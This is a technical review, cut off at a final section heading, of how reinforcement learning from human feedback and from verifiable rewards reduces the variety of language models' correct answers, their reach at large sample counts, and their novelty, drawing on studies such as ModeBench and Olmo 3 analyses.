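Token entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, often falls during the same training, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of right answer, or modes, a model has. A model that always gives the same proof has one mode, but its entropy is high if it keeps varying the wording. Entropy can also be almost zero in a model with two modes, if only the first word is uncertain and that word determines which of two proofs follows. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* defines mode collapse as rising confidence and falling entropy, so its comparison of OpenAI models provides little evidence of how many kinds of right answer survive.

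"Model collapse" is the gradual loss of rare content when developers train successive generations of models on text that earlier models wrote. It can happen with no verifier involved. The term is easy to confuse with "mode collapse". O'Mahony and colleagues' 2024 paper is titled *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* on its conference page, but the title has "Model" instead of "Mode" on the website of EleutherAI, a research group.

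Different models can also resemble one another. This is separate from each model having a single favourite answer, because those favourites could differ. On d'Aliberti and colleagues' tasks, they partly do. The researchers tested every possible pair of seven hosted models, taking four answers from each model in a pair. For all 21 pairs, the eight mixed answers included more distinct right answers than the two models averaged when each gave eight answers alone. Models are more alike on open-ended prompts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites research that found very similar outputs across many model families.

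### Measuring variety in text

Most studies of chatbots have no rule for identifying modes, so they measure how much the texts differ. Kirk and colleagues used three common measures:

- Distinct n-grams counts the different runs of one to five words in a set of answers, adjusted so that short answers gain no advantage.
- Embedding diversity uses a second model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is one minus the average similarity between answers.
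- Entailment-based diversity uses a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Contradictions raise the score and implications lower it.

The ten prime proofs would score high on n-gram diversity and, if the embedding captures their meaning, low on embedding diversity. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues tested Olmo 3, a family of open models, on story prompts. From the base model to the finished reasoning model, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used a wider range of phrases to say more similar things. Entailment has a different weakness, because it counts accidental contradictions as variety, just as it does different points of view.

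Each measure can be computed per prompt or across prompts. Per-prompt diversity compares many answers to the same question, and when it falls, resampling is less likely to produce something new. Across-prompt diversity compares one answer to each of many different questions. A drop in across-prompt diversity suggests that the model answers in a similar style whatever the question.

### Counting modes among right answers

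None of these measures checks whether an answer is right, so a model that stops making varied mistakes looks less diverse. Where a program can check answers and also identify their modes, d'Aliberti and colleagues use pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD):

PCMD = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …),

where each q is one mode's share of the right answers. It is the probability that two right answers, drawn at random, belong to different modes. For two modes with equal shares, it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. For shares of 95% and 5%, it is 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025) = 0.095. Dividing 1 by (1 − PCMD) gives the effective number of modes, which is how many equally common modes would produce the same score.

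| Shares of the right answers | PCMD | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 67%, 27%, 7% (the earlier 20, 8 and 2) | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 95%, 5% | 0.095 | 1.1 |
| 95%, and five modes at 1% each | 0.097 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.0 |

The number of distinct right answers in a batch is simpler to compute than PCMD, but it rises with accuracy and so can go up even when variety falls. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time and splits its right answers evenly between two methods. Eight samples contain 1.14 distinct right methods on average. After training, the policy is right 90% of the time and uses the first method for 95% of its right answers. Eight samples now contain 1.31 distinct right methods on average, although the second method's share of right answers has fallen from 50% to 5%. PCMD falls from 0.5 to 0.095.

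PCMD has limits too. The third and fourth rows of the table differ by four methods but have nearly the same score, so PCMD can't show whether rare methods survive. It is also undefined on a problem with fewer than two right answers. If training makes more problems solvable, they enter the average, and the score can change even if the policy behaves the same on the others.

### Summaries under RLHF

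Kirk and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2024. They trained LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries written by people. They fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. They compared three policies: the model trained only on those summaries, the same model with best-of-16 selection, and the model after RLHF with a KL penalty of 0.05. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

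RLHF produced better summaries than training on demonstrations alone, as judged by GPT-4, but its summaries for the same prompt were much less diverse, measured by distinct n-grams and by embeddings. Diversity across prompts fell less. An entailment-based measure showed no meaningful difference in diversity, either for the same prompt or across prompts. A second family of models, in five sizes, gave similar results.

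Kirk and colleagues found a loss of diversity only in summarisation, though people often cite the study as if it covered chatbots in general. They also ran initial diversity tests on models that follow general instructions and saw no meaningful difference. They suspect the measures are at fault, because these suit short texts, while instruction-following answers are long and RLHF makes them longer. That may be right, but then the tests don't show whether RLHF reduces diversity in instruction following.

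Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model without training against it, and its summaries were at least as varied across prompts as those of the demonstration-trained model, measured by n-grams and embeddings. So the reward model's scoring can't by itself explain why RLHF made summaries more alike across prompts.

The test is limited evidence for two reasons. Kirk and colleagues compared best-of-16 only on diversity across prompts, where the loss was small, and not on diversity within a prompt, where it was large. Best-of-16 can also make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, while RLHF has no such limit and can make it thousands of times as likely. A reward model that favors a narrow range of answers might therefore do little harm under light selection but a lot under heavy training.

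Nobody has explained why a stronger KL penalty reduced diversity in one set of experiments and preserved it in another. When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, per-prompt diversity fell further, even though a stronger penalty should hold a policy closer to the more varied model it started from. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' experiments on checkable problems, a stronger penalty preserved more modes, usually with some loss of accuracy.

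### Which stage of training costs what

Some diversity is lost in the training that usually comes before RLHF and RLVR. O'Mahony and colleagues measured diversity after each training stage in a controlled series of models. They found that training on demonstrations and training on rewards have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and the variety of its finished outputs. Karouzos and colleagues cite the O'Mahony paper as finding that the collapse in creative tasks happens at the reward stage. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* reports that on reasoning problems, by contrast, probability already converges on a single line of reasoning during training on demonstrations, and later reinforcement learning doesn't reverse this.

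Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the data matters more than the method. Olmo 3's developers trained three versions from one base model and released a checkpoint of each after every training stage. The table shows the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. "Preference pairs" refers to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

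| Version | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from demonstrations by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct version started from the narrowed Think checkpoint, then trained on demonstrations from more sources and regained some of the lost variety. In both versions, the largest loss came at a stage that used no verifier. However, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had gone through reinforcement learning, so part of the narrowness may have come indirectly from verifiers used in their training.

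RLVR can reduce diversity despite the 93% in the last row. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RLVR stage of the Instruct version removed 37% of the base model's diversity on its own. The last row's figure averages over tasks such as story writing that most of the RL-Zero models never trained on. That figure also counts wrong answers, so varied mistakes raise it, and these models were often wrong. They answered 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems correctly, while Think answered 93% correctly.

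Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among right answers only, to see how much of the drop in diversity came from models making fewer mistakes. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was a narrowing of the right answers. Between 57% and 64% remained on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming benchmarks.

### ModeBench: the same problems before and after RLVR

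D'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a set of problems with several right answers each, to measure mode collapse directly. Its verifier checks whether an answer is right and which mode it belongs to.

| Task | What makes two answers different | Known modes per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Colour a graph so that no neighbours match | The colouring | 6 |
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | The expression, ignoring a + b versus b + a | 5 |
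| Write a Python function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | The four divisors | 229 |
| Solve an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The equations along the way | 5 |
| Plan a snack within nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18 |

Each task has 384 training problems and 128 test problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on each task with three RLVR algorithms: GRPO; Dr.GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation; and MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are rare. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

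In 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm, PCMD was lower after training than before. The drop was starkest in Python, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after Dr.GRPO. Smaller models narrowed too. For a half-billion-parameter model, the average number of modes beyond the first in eight samples fell by about 98%.

Sampling too few answers doesn't explain the narrowing. On the graph and snack problems, the researchers drew 64 new answers per problem and compared only problems with at least two right answers both before and after training, which also excludes problems that became solvable only after training. Dr.GRPO reduced PCMD in all 30 runs, across three models. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, restored almost none of the lost variety on the half-billion-parameter model.

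Some of the training runs went badly, though. On the Python task, only 1.5% of that smallest model's groups contained both right and wrong answers, so the other 98.5% provided no training signal for Dr.GRPO. By the end of every run, the model was writing the same program for every problem.

The Python results are also weaker evidence of harm than they appear. At the easiest level, every number is at most 96, so one short function can solve every problem by returning 2 if n is even, otherwise 3 or 5 if either divides n, and otherwise 7. Once a policy finds this function, it gains little by finding the other 228 sets of divisors. The graph problems are better evidence because no single colouring works for all of them.

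### Seven hosted models

d'Aliberti and colleagues also gave the first three of ModeBench's five difficulty levels to seven models that companies offer online, with eight attempts per problem. Averaged over the tasks and levels with enough right answers from every model, the effective number of modes ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 fell in between.

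The models gave a narrow range of answers even on problems they always solved. GPT-5.6 Sol coloured all 128 of the hardest graphs correctly on all eight attempts. Two of its colourings of the same graph were identical 95% of the time, compared with the roughly 19% expected if it had chosen evenly among the valid colourings. On a sample of 32 of these graphs, 512 attempts per graph produced an average of only 1.7 different colourings.

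These figures can't show that RLVR narrowed the hosted models, since nobody outside the companies can test those models as they were before that training. The results also depend on whether explicit reasoning is on. With it switched off, Grok 4.3's PCMD rose from 0.15 to 0.36 and Kimi K3's from 0.29 to 0.43, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.23 to 0.15. A model that reasons about a graph may apply the same procedure each time, such as always trying colour 1 first. A careful person would also produce the same colouring every time and could still find another if asked, but the main test never asked for a different one.

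### Rehearsing each mode equally

Under ordinary RLVR, a mode that stops appearing in the samples gets no more reinforcement. d'Aliberti and colleagues' method can still reinforce that mode using stored examples. The first time a new mode appears for a training problem, the method stores one verified example of it, up to 16 per problem. At each later update, the policy also trains on the stored examples for one problem, all with equal weight. The method is called Re:Max when added to MaxRL and Re:Dr when added to Dr.GRPO.

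In a simplified model with one adjustable number per mode, the extra push on a stored mode is proportional to 1/k − π, where k is the number of stored modes and π is the mode's current probability. With four stored modes, one whose probability has fallen to 0.1% gets an extra push of about 0.25, whereas ordinary updates would push it with a strength proportional to 0.001. In theory, therefore, no stored mode can vanish, and this mostly held in the experiments.

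| Model | Method | Change in pass@8 (points) | Change in PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Re:Dr | +34 | +0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Re:Max | +31 | +0.30 |
| Falcon3-1B | Re:Dr | +44 | +0.27 |
| Falcon3-1B | Re:Max | +13 | +0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Re:Dr | +28 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Re:Max | +15 | +0.09 |

Each row compares the method with the same algorithm without replay, on test problems the policy never rehearsed. Accuracy and variety rose together, so mode collapse is not a necessary result of higher accuracy. On the smallest model, replay also beat eight other methods, including Lochab and colleagues' UCPO, on both measures, averaged over the five tasks. However, d'Aliberti and colleagues did not tune those eight methods for ModeBench.

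Part of the gain probably comes from rescuing stalled training. But in six comparisons where the ordinary algorithm had a reasonable signal to learn from, Re:Dr still raised pass@8 by 25 points and PCMD by 0.14.

More surprisingly, replay raised the smallest model's average PCMD even when it stored only the first right answer to each problem. The final average was 0.004 with Dr.GRPO alone, 0.22 with this reduced version, and 0.37 with full replay. In the simplified model, rehearsing a single answer should make that answer dominate. Real networks share parameters between problems, so perhaps rehearsing one kind of solution on some problems and another kind on others keeps both available for all of them. d'Aliberti and colleagues did not test this explanation.

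Replay can preserve only modes the policy has found at least once, and it needs a verifier that can distinguish between them. An ordinary mathematics answer key can't, because it checks only the final number, not the derivation. On four standard mathematics benchmarks, adding replay to MaxRL made little difference. A strong KL penalty can do better than replay where the base model is already varied, as it was on the snack problems.

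### More good answers, or more kinds of them

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, criticize earlier studies for rewarding variety among bad answers, which they consider worthless. They wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that describe an input and let the model decide what to compute, then sampled 32 programs per prompt from models at different stages of training. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors, and two valid programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test.

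By this standard, models trained on preferences, whether by reinforcement learning or on preference pairs, were more diverse than models trained only on demonstrations, because far more of their programs ran. Among valid programs alone, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more, which is consistent with the mode-collapse findings.

For example, a model might write 32 programs, of which 10 are valid and 9 of those are distinct. After preference training, 25 might be valid and 15 of those distinct. The trained model is better for a user who wants many different working programs, but the share of valid programs that are duplicates has risen from 10% to 40%. Shypula and colleagues measure how useful a batch is, while PCMD measures how the distribution that produced it has changed. If training continues after nearly every program is valid, duplication can still grow, but the number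 of valid programs can barely increase.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), by contrast, report no loss of variety in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*. They reward open-ended answers for containing key terms from reference answers and for passing automatic style checks. This seems likely to make answers more alike, so they tested for it with Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with other answers to the same prompt. Lower scores mean more variety. Their method scored 24.0, compared with 23.9 for training with an ordinary reward model and 23.7 for the developer's own instruction-tuned version.

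This shows that the method makes wording no more repetitive than its two rivals do. The answers could still have become less varied in meaning, as the Olmo 3 stories did even while their phrasing became more diverse. Both rivals have been through training that may itself narrow a model, so matching them is weak evidence that the method preserves variety. Five samples per prompt would also miss most changes among less common answers.

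### When sameness is wanted

Narrowing can improve a model's answers or make them misleading. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares the range of models' outputs with the range in their training data. It finds that models write efficient code more often than the data would suggest. It also finds that they write only positive reviews of books that divided real readers, which misleads anyone who wants to know how people received the book.

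Whether this narrowing is a problem depends on what the verifier measures. If it scores speed as well as correctness, a model that concentrates on the fastest correct program is doing what the developer asked for. If it only checks whether an answer passes, RLVR sometimes settles on the best correct answer, but the training doesn't favor that answer over other correct ones. Training on human preferences has a different problem, because raters may reward an answer for sounding familiar.

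Having varied right answers can help when circumstances change. d'Aliberti and colleagues took four right answers from each policy and then withdrew an option, such as one colour or one ingredient. Re:Dr was more likely than plain Dr.GRPO to have at least one answer that still worked, by 20 percentage points on the graphs and 10 on the snacks. The difference was 0.1 points on the equation-solving task, where both policies nearly always took the same route.

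## Lost reach: whether the missing solutions are gone or only rarely tried

A policy's reach is the set of problems it can solve within a large but finite number of samples, so it depends on how many samples are allowed. If a policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 256 samples will include a right answer about 23% of the time, and 2,048 samples about 87% of the time. Studies of reach usually allow 64 to 1,024 samples per problem and report pass@k with k set to that limit.

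A policy can lose most of its methods without losing reach, because it needs only one working method for each problem. Its reach shrinks only when every correct answer to some problem becomes too rare to appear in its samples.

A missing answer may have a probability of exactly zero. Language models almost never assign zero themselves, but common sampling settings do. Top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the most likely next tokens that together hold 95% of the probability and discards the rest. An answer that needs a discarded token will never appear, however many samples a user takes.

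More often, the probability is above zero but too small for a right answer to be likely within the sampling budget. Sampling alone can't distinguish this case from a probability of zero. If 2,048 samples contain no right answer, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 700.

The model may also be able to finish a solution that it now rarely starts. Suppose it chooses a certain first step once in 10,000 attempts and completes half of the solutions that begin that way. It then succeeds by that route once in 20,000 attempts, which looks like inability. But if someone wrote the first step for it, it would succeed half the time.

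### The crossover at large k

The debate over reach intensified when *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR-trained models with their base models at large k. The mathematics tests used Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from school problems (GSM8K) to the AIME 2024 competition. The study also tested programming models and a model that reads images. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models improved faster as k increased and overtook them at a k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128.

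Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems and give exact figures for it in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*.

| Samples (k) | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, GRPO | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 7.4% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 83.8% | 84.6% | 16.0% | 19.1% |
| 8 | 88.2% | 86.6% | 20.9% | 22.6% |
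| 16 | 90.8% | 88.3% | 26.4% | 26.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 53.3% | 46.7% |

The crossover comes by k = 8 on MATH-500 and by k = 16 on AIME 2025. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there at k = 256 is two problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at sampling solutions it already had, without giving it new ones. On AIME 2024, their 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a batch of programming problems, the starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one other.

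Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times per problem, it solved all 29. These problems are easy, so the result may not carry over to hard ones.

The loss of reach grows over a training run. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on some of the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH and tested it on others. In the first 150 steps, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. In the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose only another 3 points, while pass@256 fell by more than 4.

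The crossover isn't universal, even in the paper's own results. Of the six RLVR algorithms compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model at pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, and all six beat it on MATH500, by up to 1.2 points. RLVR therefore shrinks reach in many runs, especially long ones, but not in all.

### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. At least one of 1,024 random guesses would be right about 64% of the time, so pass@1024 can count a problem as solved when the model only guessed the answer.

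Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that such guesses inflate the base model's scores. They count a sample as right only if both its answer and its reasoning are right. An 8-billion-parameter judge model checks each piece of reasoning several times, and they report results under lenient, strict and majority rules for combining its verdicts. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR-trained version of it. On ordinary pass@k, the base model catches up with the trained model and sometimes overtakes it. When the reasoning must also be right, the trained model stays ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

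Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection that correct answers might be lucky guesses, and checked some of the reasoning by hand. They looked at the hardest problems each model solved, with an average accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. In these small samples, lucky guesses helped both models about equally. The crossover also appears in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

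Guessing therefore explains some of the base model's lead on AIME, at least for the larger model, but it can't explain the programming results. The two teams still disagree about AIME 2024. They used different models, and their standards may also differ. Wen and colleagues require the reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, so their judge may fail a correct solution that skips steps, and base models may write more of those.

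Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning even though its reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and a fifth of the samples use sound reasoning. The average reward is then 0.26. Sound samples score above that on average and flawed ones below it, so updates make sound reasoning more common. The proof assumes large groups that contain both right and wrong answers. This helps explain why pass@1 rises, but the proof doesn't cover problems on which every sample fails, which a policy would have to start solving to extend its reach.

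### Longer training and outside help

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that most RLVR runs stop too early. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that reinforcement learning only amplifies what the base model could already do. They report that with prolonged training, models find strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". But Wen and colleagues note that the ProRL team also acknowledged a loss of reach as measured by pass@k. The two findings are compatible if training adds some solutions and loses others.

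Running the same recipe for longer is evidently not enough. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one run unchanged caused performance to drop sharply on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems. The researchers had to reset the optimizer and the reference policy, the model from which the KL penalty measures distance. Resetting the reference to the current policy allows training to move further from the original base model. Even ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps, and in some cases reversed, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*. NVIDIA proposes taking more samples per problem. Yue and colleagues had seen a small benefit from going from 8 samples to 32, though the base model still overtook the trained one.

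The largest reported gains in reach come from Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Sample each training problem up to 256 times and record how many attempts the model needs before its first success.
2. Pick 10 problems that the model barely solves and 10 just beyond its reach, have a teacher model write solutions to them, and train on those solutions.
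3. Run GRPO on a range of problems suited to the model's current level.

After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models and three benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than the base models' average. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

This does not contradict Yue and colleagues, who found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base model at every k. The models in the curriculum may have learned to solve new problems from the teacher, while GRPO made the new methods reliable. Surprisingly, the curriculum used only about 20 written solutions per round. If so few examples are enough, the models may already have been close to solving many of these problems.

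### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

In ordinary mathematics nobody can list every valid solution, so it is hard to tell which ones a policy has lost. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this difficulty by using Countdown, a puzzle whose solutions a program can list in full. The player must combine three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9, for example, a player can make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Zhou and Li call a solution's first number and operator its entrance, so both of these solutions share the entrance "4 ×".

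They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and tested it on 150 new puzzles. Coverage is the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appear in 320 samples, averaged over the puzzles.

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 75 | 0.129 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
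| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 0.051 to 0.285, while coverage fell by two-thirds. The paper's text describes the rise in pass@1 as more than fiftyfold, but its table shows a 5.6-fold rise from step 50. The increase is fiftyfold only when measured from step 25.

Whether coverage rises or falls over training also depends on the starting point. Coverage peaks at step 50, but the final policy still has slightly more than the base model. The base model's low score mostly reflects formatting, since fewer than 3% of its outputs were in the required format. Step 50 is a reasonable baseline because it is the first checkpoint with reliable formatting.

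At step 275, the policy could no longer solve 33 of the puzzles it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 samples per puzzle. It solved none that it had missed at step 50. On the 58 puzzles it solved at both steps, coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286.

Zhou and Li then tested whether the late policy could finish solutions it no longer started. They chose an entrance that leads to a solution and wrote it for the model, as in "Let me try: 4 *". The model completed a solution with the chosen entrance 1.8% of the time without this help and 21.2% of the time with it. With the same help, the policy at step 50 did so only 11.3% of the time. Training had made the policy better at finishing these solutions but less likely to start them.

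The jump from 1.8% to 21.2% overstates the effect, because a valid solution found without help counts as a failure if it begins any other way. If every valid solution counts, success rises from 6.0% to 26.1%. The entrance is also a hint, since the program picked it from those that work.

A cleaner test used 28 entrances that the policy took at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these entrances, the step-275 policy's completion rate was 52.9%, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 policy. They also inserted a workable entrance into the step-275 policy's own failed attempts at the 33 lost puzzles. It then reached a matching solution 17.6% of the time. With an empty insertion at the same point, it reached some valid solution 11.7% of the time, so part of the recovery comes from getting a second try.

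The probabilities of individual tokens show the same pattern. Zhou and Li measured how much less likely each token in valid solutions became between training steps 25 and 275. Tokens up to the first operator became about 90 times less likely on average, and later ones only about 1.3 times. A second model, trained with GRPO, showed a similar contrast.

In Countdown, the trained model can finish many of the missing solutions but rarely starts them. Longer problems leave more room for mistakes after the first step. Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that the base model had found but the trained models never used, and the trained models then reached the right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500.

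Recovering the lost solutions is harder than this suggests. Asking the late policy for a different method raised coverage only from 0.111 to 0.125. Blending the step-50 weights into layers 20 to 28 raised it to 0.152 with no loss of pass@1. That is 37% more than the late policy's coverage, but it recovers much less than 37% of the coverage lost in training. Taking half the samples from each checkpoint raised coverage to 0.211 but lowered pass@1 from 0.278 to 0.161.

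Zhou and Li found no such loss of reach on six ordinary mathematics benchmarks. After RLVR, average pass@64 went from 75.4% to 76.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and stayed at 77.4% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Yue and colleagues tested models from the same series, and k = 64 may be too small to show the crossover. Olmo 3's developers apply RLVR after two other stages of training, and the RLVR stage raised its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%. A model that is well prepared before RLVR may gain reach at values of k where other models' scores barely change.

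### Overtraining

Yuan and colleagues blame lost reach on overtraining, by which they mean that updates continue on problems the policy has already solved. If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the benefit to pass@k from a small increase in p is proportional to

k × (1 − p)^(k−1).

At k = 256, the slope of pass@k with respect to p, the chance that a single sample is right, is 256 when p is zero, about 20 when p is 1%, and less than a trillionth when p is one in eight. GRPO with eight samples per problem learns only from groups that contain at least one right answer. One success in eight suggests a p of about one in eight, where pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Even allowing for the possibility that the success was lucky, Yuan and colleagues estimate that raising p improves pass@256 about 32 times as much on a problem with no successes in eight as on a problem with one.

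During the training run, the share of problems that the model answered correctly at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, and pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

This explains why the later updates don't help, but not why they do harm. Making a solved problem's right answers more likely can't lower that problem's own pass@k, even if all the answers end up using one method. The harm presumably reaches other problems through shared parameters. On one GSM8K problem in Zhou and Li's study, 10 of the base model's 59 right answers worked backwards from the final number, and after RLVR none of the 64 samples did. The policy still solves that problem. But if it works backwards less often in general, it may no longer solve a problem that needs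 that method.

Yuan and colleagues also tracked 976 test problems. The base model solved 711 of them within 256 samples. By the end of training, the policy no longer solved 152 of those, but it solved 38 of the other 265. Two batches of samples from an unchanged policy would also differ by chance, but gains and losses would then be about equal, so the net loss is real. The gains are less certain, because only 3 of the 38 gained problems had at least five correct samples after training, while 32 of the 152 lost problems had that many before it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that RLVR does extend reach and that larger losses hide the gains, but their counts support the larger losses better than the extended reach.

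Yuan and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from training only on problems for which the model got no right answers in eight samples. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, without a teacher. Training on these problems wouldn't work under GRPO, which gets no signal from a group of answers that all fail. They instead give each wrong answer a reward of −1, which pushes probability away from the failed attempts and toward everything else. The model could already solve some of these problems, since a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time fails eight times in a row about 66% of the time.

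The full method also trains on problems with one to three successes, at lower weights. Its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's on three benchmarks and three problems higher on AIME 2025, so the method mostly prevents losses. Its pass@1 was 1 to 3 points below GRPO's on MATH-500, AIME 2025 and a set of olympiad problems. Each result comes from a single training run.

### When lost reach matters

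Lost reach matters to someone who can generate hundreds of answers and has a checker to pick out the right one, as in a search for a proof that Lean can verify. Someone who takes a single answer from a model loses nothing when pass@256 falls. With a perfect checker, the success rate with k answers is pass@k. In Yuan and colleagues' MATH-500 results, the GRPO model would be the better choice with 4 samples per problem and the base model with 256.

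Much of the base model's extra reach is useless without a very accurate checker, though. When only 1% of the answers to a problem are right, a checker that accepts 1% of the wrong ones will let through about as many wrong answers as right ones.

Lost reach also limits further training, because RLVR can reinforce only the correct answers that the model samples. If the model's success rate on a problem falls from 1% to 0.01%, a later round of training will have roughly a hundredth as many correct answers to reinforce.

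The remedy depends on why the solution is missing. A few worked examples or some earlier weights may be enough to bring it back if the policy can still finish it, but a policy that never could needs a teacher or a different way of exploring. A developer with an early checkpoint can test whether the late policy can still finish a solution that the early one found by giving it the opening.

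## Loss of novelty: answers unlike those the verifier knows

An answer can be new in three different ways:

- It is new to the model if the base model would almost never have given it.
- It is new to people if nobody has published it.
- It is new to the verifier if it is unlike the training examples, reference answers or other material from which developers built the verifier.

A policy that first uses proof by induction halfway through training is doing something new for that policy, but mathematicians have used induction for centuries. A sonnet about a broken dishwasher may be the first of its kind and still resemble the poems that raters scored to train a reward model. The Persian ghazal is a very old form, but a reward model fitted to English chatbot conversations has probably never scored one. Of these three answers, only the ghazal directly tests the verifier's confidence.

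Novelty also doesn't guarantee value. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) studies a measure of creativity based on how rarely a text's word sequences occur in a corpus of trillions of tokens. About 91% of the expressions it ranked as highly novel did not strike readers as creative. An expert writer rated "that's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" as creative in its context, although its word sequences are fairly common. A verifier that gives most unusual text a low score is therefore usually right, and any loss comes from the unusual text it wrongly scores low.

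### The argument and its premises

The argument that training on a verifier's confidence reduces novelty has three premises:

1. A learned verifier gives high scores mainly to answers like its training data.
2. Training moves the policy's probability toward answers with high scores.
3. New answers are unlike the verifier's training data.

If all three hold, training makes new answers rarer. But the argument doesn't account for how often unusual attempts succeed, which training can also change. Suppose training cuts the share of attempts that take an unusual approach from 10% to 1%, but raises the success rate of those attempts from one in 100,000 to one in 100. The policy would then give unusual correct answers 100 times as often, even though it has become more conventional.

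### Verifiers that can judge strange answers

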